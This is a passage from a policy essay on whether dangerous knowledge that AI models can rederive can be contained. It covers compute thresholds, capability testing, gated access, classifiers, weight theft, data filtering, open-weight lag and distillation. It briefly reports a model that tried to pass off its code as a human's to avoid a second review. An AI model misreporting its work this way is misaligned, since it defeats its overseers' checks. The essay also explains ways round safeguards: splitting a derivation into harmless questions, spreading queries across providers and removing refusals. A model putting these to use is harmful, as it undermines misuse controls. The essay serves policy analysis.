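One model's success rate can be estimated because OpenAI reported how many problems it attempted. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. According to company figures in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and the results fell into 372 groups, a success rate of about 9%. The results include a faster way to multiply matrices and a proof of the unique games conjecture, a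 central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Fortnow also noted that the model had failed on more than 90% of the problems and had brought P versus NP no closer to a solution.

So this model would probably not have solved a randomly chosen open problem with the small amount of effort OpenAI applied. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

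Whether more effort would have solved many more problems depends on why the success rate was about 9%. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts at each would solve about 91% of them. If only 9.3% of the problems were within the model's reach, 25 attempts at each would solve no more problems than one attempt would. The truth is surely somewhere between, but the published success rate doesn't show where. The Riemann work is a single case in which a second, longer attempt helped.

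Rederiving a secret may also be easier than solving an open problem, because somebody has already derived the secret once. Many open problems could be unsolvable with present methods, and some of the conjectures among them are presumably false. However, someone looking for a secret may not know exactly what it is, whereas mathematicians had stated all of OpenAI's problems precisely.

None of the results described here came from an open-weight model, and it isn't established whether any open-weight model could match them. The nearest evidence comes from a master's project at Tsinghua University. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, would have earned a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But the Olympiad is for high-school students, and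 its problems have known solutions. A fair test is also difficult now, because the proofs from October and November are public and a model that has read them can repeat them without being able to derive them. Open-weight models have tended to follow closed ones after a delay, so even a clear failure today would be weak evidence about what they can do next year.

### Where a regulator could draw the line

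A regulator who wants to restrict every sufficiently capable model needs a rule for identifying those models. Any rule will miss some models that can derive the result and catch others that can't. Missing a capable model is the worse error for containment, because one can be enough to defeat it. But restricting harmless models burdens developers and users without improving containment, and gives governments a reason to stay out of the scheme.

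The simplest rule uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A regulator can estimate it before training begins, and a developer can't easily disguise it. But it leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes roughly two. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Ignoring the extra computation needed for long texts, the same model would need about 2.8 × 10^19 operations, or one four-millionth as many, to write 14 million tokens, the number Anthropic's model used on 3-SAT. A search 10,000 times longer would still use less than 1% of the training compute. Further training on ten billion tokens about one subject would add 0.05%.

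A model just under a compute threshold can gain a great deal of ability without a noticeable rise in its training compute. As training methods improve, developers also need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold misses more models each year. It also covers enormous models built to generate video, even though they may be no use for deriving dangerous knowledge.

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score, measures ability more directly. But the score is an average, and a single result can be enough to defeat containment. On OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the model scored only about 9%, yet it settled hundreds of questions that had defeated specialists. A regulator who restricted only models scoring above 50% would have let it through. The score also depends on how much time, how many attempts and which tools the examiner allows, so two honest examiners can put the same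 model on opposite sides of the line. A developer who wants to avoid regulation can also train the model to do badly on the benchmark. Conversely, a high score on general questions may reflect wide reading, with no ability to find anything new.

The remaining option is to test for the dangerous ability directly. Zhang describes the main methods: automated question sets, attempts by experts to draw out harmful help, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Many developers have published policies under which a worrying result triggers stronger safeguards. These tests come closest to measuring what a regulator needs to know, and it's hard to dismiss a result that reveals the ability, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence because the tester may have given up too early. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators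 in February 2026 that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but can't show that one is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive tests it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Testing whether a model can rederive a secret requires an examiner who already knows it, which limits the work to a few people with clearance. If the model passes, the test leaves a new copy of the derivation in the examiner's files and adds one more holder who might leak it. Nobody can write such a test for dangerous results that have not been found yet. An examiner can substitute harmless problems of similar difficulty, such as theorems proved after the model's training ended, but must then guess how well skill at those problems carries over to dangerous ones.

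The rules work better together. Training compute can serve as an easy first filter, followed by testing for the models above the threshold. The threshold should be well below the level at which danger is expected, and hosted models should be tested again whenever their tools or training change. The filter would still miss small models that somebody later improves.

### Judging a model by its strongest user

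Every dangerous-capability test depends on an assumption about who is using the model. Zhang proposes that testers specify this imagined user's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time in advance. A model that is harmless when used by someone with a laptop and a free weekend may be dangerous when used by a team with a data centre and two years.

The developer of a hosted model has some control over which of these users it serves and can cut off those who run suspiciously large searches. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so the relevant question is what the best-equipped person likely to want the result could get from the model after retraining it, connecting it to good tools and running it many times. A test of the model as released, with its refusals in place and an hour per question, doesn't measure this. Before releasing its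 open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI examined how tampering would affect them. Zhang reports that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. One of the two organizations behind it is Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The framework recommends that open-weight developers set the capability levels that trigger action lower than developers of closed models do, because safeguards absorb some of the risk from a closed model but may not do so for a published one. This would apply only to models near the frontier, which would exempt most open releases.

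They also note that the largest open-weight models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is more reassuring when each misuse requires a new run of the model than when the result fits on a page. The hardware requirement limits how many people can derive such a result, but those people can pass it on to anyone, so one well-equipped group is enough to invalidate a test that assumed an ordinary user.

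Testers should plan for a user with money, skill and patience who can't build a comparable model alone, not for the strongest user imaginable. A government with its own leading laboratory could probably derive the dangerous knowledge without any published model, so a rule written to stop it would forbid nearly every release without keeping the knowledge from that government. Testers also have to consider what the user could do in a few years with tools that don't exist yet, because the published weights will still be available.

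## How a single model is restricted, and what changes when its weights are public

After a regulator has identified the capable models, someone still has to stop each one from giving users the dangerous result. Toby Shevlane described the general method in *Structured access* (2022). A developer offers a model's abilities through a controlled interface instead of handing over the model, so people can use the safe abilities while the dangerous ones stay out of general reach. The developer has to limit what users do with the model and stop them from escaping those limits by altering or reverse-engineering it. Both are much easier with a hosted model, because users don't have a copy of the model file.

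### Choosing who gets in

The simplest way to restrict a model is to give almost nobody access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and wanted better safeguards before offering any model of that class widely. In June it invited about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

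According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They still had access two weeks later, but reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

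The weakness in this case was the list of people and companies with access to the model, and nobody had to trick the model itself. The risk of an outsider getting in rises as that list grows. If each of 200 organizations had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be about 18%.

In October Anthropic moved from a single list to graded access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, each of which relaxes the model's safeguards by a different amount:

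- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It sets no default limit on the number of users in an organization.
- *Red Team Access* is for organizations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission. They may enrol up to 75 people and must carry out background checks.
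- *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payments. It allows up to 25 people per organization, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. The Glasswing partners moved into this tier.

All three tiers include the Mythos models. In six months, some form of access to models of this class went from about 50 chosen organizations to any security professional who can pass the checks. This helps defenders, who need the tools, but it also means that many more people could lose a password, lie on the form or pass on what they find. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, but that helps only after it has noticed a problem.

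The checks also give the company a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories are converging on selective access, and so help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

### Filters, records and withdrawal

Most users never apply to a programme like this, so their limits have to be built into the service. Developers start by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that this training doesn't remove the model's ability to fulfil those requests. A cleverly worded request, known as a *jailbreak*, can still get the model to comply. Developers therefore add *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering.

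Anthropic relied on classifiers in June 2026, when it released a stronger model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable's classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When they detect one in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Software that calls Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a substitute model. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

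This routing withholds the stronger model's extra ability but still allows some help with the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that by the autumn, blocked biology requests were going to a newer substitute, Opus 5, while requests about attack techniques still went to Opus 4.8. The substitutes have their own safeguards, but the routing protects a secret only if the substitute can't derive it, even over many attempts.

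The classifiers have held up fairly well in tests. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would work on nearly any request, and found none. An outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This is a sensible aim against criminals who need the model's help for every attack, but it gives much less protection to a result that fits on one page, because someone needs to extract it only once.

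Part of this robustness comes from blocking much harmless work. At its launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and months later Anthropic still advised professional biologists and drug developers against using it. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this the *misuse-use tradeoff*. Restrictions that act more directly on an ability tend to block more of its legitimate uses. They prefer measures that limit the harm later on, such as taking down faked images, but they accept blunt restrictions on the ability when the possible harm is severe and later measures don't work well enough.

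Some attacks only become visible across many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days. It also charges for certain refusals, including those about biology, so that someone who probes the classifiers thousands of times has to pay for it.

Finally, the developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US export directive, and later restored them. A suspension immediately stops people from using the model to derive new results, but it doesn't affect results they have already saved.

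### Why a derivation is harder to police than a lookup

These controls work best when someone tries to look up a secret. If the developer knows the secret text or formula, a classifier can compare each answer with it. But if the user derives the secret with the model's help, the answers may contain nothing that resembles it until the last step, which the user can do on paper.

Cocks's method is a good illustration because it combined ordinary pieces of mathematics. Suppose GCHQ had wanted to stop a chatbot from revealing the method in 1973. A filter could easily have blocked requests for a cipher that needs no shared key. But a user could have asked whether anyone knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a very large number and, on another day, what happens to remainders when numbers are raised to high powers. Students often ask both questions. A user who had already thought of Ellis's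 idea could have combined the answers without the chatbot's help, as Cocks did in less than an hour.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls deliberate attempts of this kind decomposition attacks. They exploit a grey zone of requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. A vaccine researcher and someone who intends harm could ask how antibodies recognize a virus in exactly the same words. The rest of the conversation doesn't establish who is asking or why, because users can lie about their job and purpose.

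Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and letting users unlock categories of knowledge by proving who they are. An identity check costing less than $2 per user would unlock moderately sensitive categories, while the most sensitive would require something like an official certificate for handling dangerous microbes. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, compared with the roughly 0.5% that existing classifiers wrongly refuse. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down entirely into pieces that harmless work also needs.

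That concession matters most for the secrets that are easiest to rederive. Pathogen biology is a small subject with licensed laboratories, so a developer can restrict it and ask users for a certificate. Mathematics isn't among Fable's four blocked subjects, and it's hard to see how it could be, because engineers, students and programmers use it routinely and number theory requires no licence. A developer can block requests to attack a particular cipher, but the reasoning that leads to a new attack may look like any other algebra.

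Verifying a user's identity also provides little evidence of what that person will do with a result. Diffie and Hellman, for example, would have passed any reasonable check, and they published their work on public-key cryptography.

Users can also spread the steps out over time or between companies. Fable's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, and the stored records let Anthropic connect requests made weeks apart. But a user can wait for the records to expire or put half the questions to another company's model. Each developer would then see only harmless fragments, and rival companies don't normally share their customers' questions.

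But splitting up a derivation takes skill, because the user has to know which pieces to ask for, and someone who knows that has already done much of the work. A beginner would have to give the model the whole problem, and a classifier could then inspect the long reasoning in its answer. So the restrictions on a hosted model probably stop most beginners and some experts, which would prevent much ordinary misuse but may not be enough to contain dangerous knowledge.

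### The copy without restrictions

A developer that restricts a model for the public still has the unrestricted version. To measure the dangers of Mythos 5, Anthropic used an early "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a model refuse. Besides employees, its users included outside specialists in biological defence, whom Anthropic had asked to test how much the model could help with a weapon. Such tests are necessary, but each one increases the number of people who have seen what the unrestricted model can do.

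Anthropic's staff also used Mythos 5 extensively in their own work before its release. One shortcoming Anthropic lists is that the model once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The incident was minor, but it means that a developer has to monitor its own AI agents as well as its customers, because an agent that gets round internal checks could release a result without any user asking for it.

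Someone might also steal the weights. A thief would get the whole model without the classifiers, identity checks and records, which stay on the developer's computers. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't believe that such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Neither point is very reassuring for containment, because priorities can change once a model is known to hold something valuable, and a similar risk at every leading company means a thief could take a capable model from any of several places.

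A state that stole the weights would be another holder in the survival formula, one that the original developer could not influence.

### What publication takes away

Publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would have had to steal. Hardly any of the protections around a hosted model remain:

| Protection | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users have to find a way round them | Users can remove them |
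| Classifiers | Check every request | Run only if the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The developer keeps records | Nobody sees what a private copy does |
| Identity checks and tiers | The developer decides who gets which abilities | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Withdrawal | The developer can cut off one user or everyone | Nobody can recall the copies |

Of these protections, only trained refusals are part of the weights, and people routinely remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, offers thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with every safeguard deliberately removed. After OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, hundreds of such versions appeared. So a person who wants an unrestricted copy can download one without knowing how to make it.

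Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further for an innocent purpose, and standard tests often fail to reveal this, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Licences don't help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes.

The most serious change is that the developer can no longer withdraw the model, which makes every other mistake permanent. Anderljung and Hazell stress that a developer can't undo an open release even if severe harm begins to appear. A company that hosts its model can tighten lax classifiers the same afternoon it discovers the problem, but a company that publishes weights has to get the decision right before the release. In the notation used earlier, publication permanently removes a model from R(t), the set of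 restricted models.

### Building the restriction into the weights

If the protections around a model disappear on release, the developer can try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. One way is *unlearning*, training a finished model until it no longer seems to know a subject. So far this has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Rathi and Radford cite a series of studies in which a few steps of further training brought it back.

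*Data filtering* removes the subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out of a released model. The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. They used a blocklist and a classifier to find and remove documents related to weapons of mass destruction, then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. Rathi and Radford report that the filtered model was ten times as resistant to deliberate retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training.

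Removing whole documents is a crude method, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. A model can also learn a surprising amount from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could produce some basic French after training on English documents that occasionally contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens.

Because their models were too small to do anything dangerous, the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained a classifier to recognize medical tokens from the surrounding text. Then they trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models, they left the medical tokens in the text, but the training process ignored them when it adjusted the weights. For others, they also replaced each medical token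 with a blank marker, so the model never saw it.

The replacement method had the strongest effect. It made the largest model as poor at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. With filtering of whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one 30th. On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed. Biology scores fell slightly, as one would expect of a subject so close to medicine.

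The factor of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, not how much training an attacker would need to teach it the missing subject. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by training the models on medical papers until they caught up with an unfiltered one. The largest model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, so filtering is a real improvement over unlearning. But larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, and a model with a trillion parameters would be more than 500 times the size of the largest one in this experiment. How well filtering resists retraining at that size remains unknown.

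When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens to mimic classifier errors, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely suspicious, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

*Modular training* would keep the dangerous knowledge but confine it to one part of the model. Gradient routing tries to do this by controlling which parameters change when the model learns from a given text. Wybitul proposes combining it with unlearning to build a small expert module for each sensitive subject. When a question activates a module, a separate system would check whether the user has permission. An attacker who prevented the module from activating to avoid this check would also lose access to the knowledge in it. A developer might publish the main model and keep the modules private.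 But Wybitul calls the design entirely theoretical, and it would work only if the main model couldn't reconstruct what the modules contain.

Rathi and Radford suggest a simpler division, with a filtered model for the general public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train both from scratch, because it could add the missing material to the filtered model fairly cheaply. The same work would still be expensive for most attackers.

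### Knowledge and the ability to work it out

Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from rederiving that knowledge. A well-kept secret is already missing from the training data. Diffie and Hellman made their discovery without having seen GCHQ's papers. To stop a model from repeating such a discovery, a developer would have to remove the ideas behind it, which in Cocks's case were prime numbers and remainders. A model without those would be useless for most mathematics and a good deal of programming.

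A model can also look up what its training left out. Rathi and Radford note that in O'Brien and colleagues' work, document filtering failed when an attacker supplied the missing material along with the question, whereas safeguards added after training still worked. A developer could train the model not to search for dangerous material, or monitor its searches. But if those measures were reliable, there would be less reason to filter the data, and both are lost when the weights are public.

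Filtering can still make misuse harder. A user who has to supply the missing material must first find it and recognize which parts matter, which is difficult for a beginner. Filtering is also a better defence for subjects that depend on laboratory measurements than for mathematics, because a model that has never seen the measurements can't easily replace them by reasoning. A search tool won't find them either if they aren't publicly available.

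Rathi and Radford see a further advantage even if very capable models learn to get round the gaps in their knowledge. Such a model would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which would give classifiers much more text in which to detect danger. This helps only with hosted models, because whoever runs a private copy decides whether to monitor its reasoning. Their experiments also don't show how hard it would be for a strong model to work out medicine from biology. They measured what small models knew and how quickly further training restored the missing knowledge, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters isn't much of a test of original reasoning.

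If filtering makes retraining a model 13 times as expensive, that expense also falls mainly on the first group to do it. One well-equipped group can publish the retrained weights, just as others already publish versions of models without refusals, and everyone else can then download them.

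## How quickly a capability spreads

Premise 3 is that the set of capable models grows and includes open-weight models and models built in other countries. At any given time, a few companies own the strongest models and can restrict them. But any model that is good enough can derive a dangerous result, and such a model gets cheaper to build every year. How long containment can last depends on how fast that cost falls and how soon somebody publishes a capable model that everyone can download.

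### Cheaper training helps leaders and followers

In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper chips and better methods. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, researchers halved the computing needed for the photograph task about every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

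For a developer who invests i dollars in training, Pilz and colleagues write the resulting performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so a developer can reach a fixed performance p with a smaller investment i, and more developers can afford it each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A developer can also get a higher p from the same i, which they call the *performance effect*. Every developer benefits from this, but the biggest spenders reach levels of performance that nobody has reached before.

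Leaders can therefore stay ahead while their older abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to reach other developers later. They add that a lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. Deriving a particular result also has a ceiling. Once a follower's model can derive it, the leader's ability to derive it faster doesn't make the result any safer.

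In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy. A policy with a *frontier target* covers the best models of the day, whatever they can do, and can concentrate on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* covers a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive at first, but it soon gets cheaper, so the policy has to cover more and more people.

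Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A dangerous result is a fixed-capability target because it stays the same while the models improve.

Suppose that a model able to derive some result first needs 10^26 training operations, and that the requirement then falls r-fold every year. It reaches a lower level C after

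ln(10^26 / C) / ln(r)

years. With chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take 100,000 chips about a month. A thousand chips can do 10^24 in the same time, and eight chips can do 10^23 in a year.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Time until 10^24 is enough | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
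| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Toner gives eight chips in a basement as an example of something export controls can't prevent. At every rate in the table, a capability that needs one of the world's largest clusters today comes within reach of a basement setup like this in ten years or less, and would do so sooner if chips got cheaper.

### How fast the requirement falls

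Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the published estimates and found rates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its reviewer's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the rates in that range, the requirement in the example above would reach 10^24 in 1.2 to 6.6 years.

The range is so wide because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose how much computing they used, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few cover a long period. Some statistical models also wrongly assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Correcting that assumption could make one published rate up to nine times slower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out progress in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason.

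Many of these estimates concern efficiency at the frontier. Ho and colleagues, for example, found in 2024 that the computing needed for the main stage of training had fallen about threefold a year since 2012. Containment depends more on how fast others can catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Followers know the level is attainable and can often learn from the leader's publications or model.

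The best-known catch-up estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 60 a year. It is based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores, a line is fitted through the models that reached the score with less computing than any earlier model, which gives a yearly rate for that score. A weighted average of these rates is about 57-fold, and the median is 16-fold.

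Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowers the average only to 44-fold and doesn't change the median. A critic had objected that the result depends on these two inefficient models. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computing to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The critic withdrew that part of the objection. A more serious problem is that the rates for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold, so the method can't be very precise. Later models may also do well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks. Even so, both sides eventually forecast a fall of more than tenfold over the next year on this measure.

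Small groups may benefit less than these averages suggest. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. If other improvements also work best at large scale, the step from 1,000 chips to eight would take longer than the table implies.

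### How far behind open-weight models are

Once someone publishes a capable model, others can use it without training their own. The usual way to measure the *open-weight lag* is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between them.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version limited to cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

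Other comparisons use data from independent testers. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, as measured by the testing group METR. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Another comparison uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with private ones.

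| Measure | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general abilities | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
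| Artificial Analysis index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Some of the differences come from timing. The newest figure, 93 days, is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no open-weight model has beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka finds that several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch.

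The choice of test matters more. The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice that on public ones, probably because some developers train their models on the published questions or very similar ones. But private tests can make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may set the models up incorrectly.

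The gap between open-weight and closed models can also be wider on harder and longer tasks. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, it matched only a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging several years of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written.

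All these measures are counted from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the capability for some time by then. If a laboratory's internal model reaches a level three months before release and an open-weight model reaches it four months after, the true lag is seven months. The extra three months give a developer that is looking for dangers more time to find them and prepare, but they don't delay when everyone else gets the capability.

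A patient user may also not need to wait for open-weight models to catch up fully, because repeated attempts can make up for some lack of ability. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with a closed model and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, so the same money buys nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

### One dangerous ability that spread

An average over many abilities poorly predicts any particular one, because a developer can train for that ability specifically. Hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, is an example. AISI reported in July that open-weight models were closing in on February's closed models, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in April.

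A month later the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the danger and gave the model to selected security partners first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

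In the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on software by itself. In about five months, this ability had spread from a few chosen organizations to anyone with the hardware. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 lower on a cybersecurity index, at 160 to Mythos Preview's 165, though some scores rest on only a few tests. By then the best closed models had reached 171.

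The 11-point gap between GLM-5.3 and the leading models matters for a frontier target, but a fixed-capability target only requires a high enough score, and GLM-5.3's 160 is enough for some purposes. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Learning from the leader's answers

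Followers can save computing through *distillation*. A follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers serve as worked examples that the follower would otherwise have to find by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing.

DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes researchers distilling DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into smaller ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%. The largest of the small models scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with about a twentieth as many parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and by more for a narrow one.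 The larger reduction is the worrying one for dangerous knowledge, since a follower who wants only one dangerous result needs only a narrow ability.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies use on their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged in February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of nearly 29 million more, through 25,000 fake accounts. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI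 Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation aimed at Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

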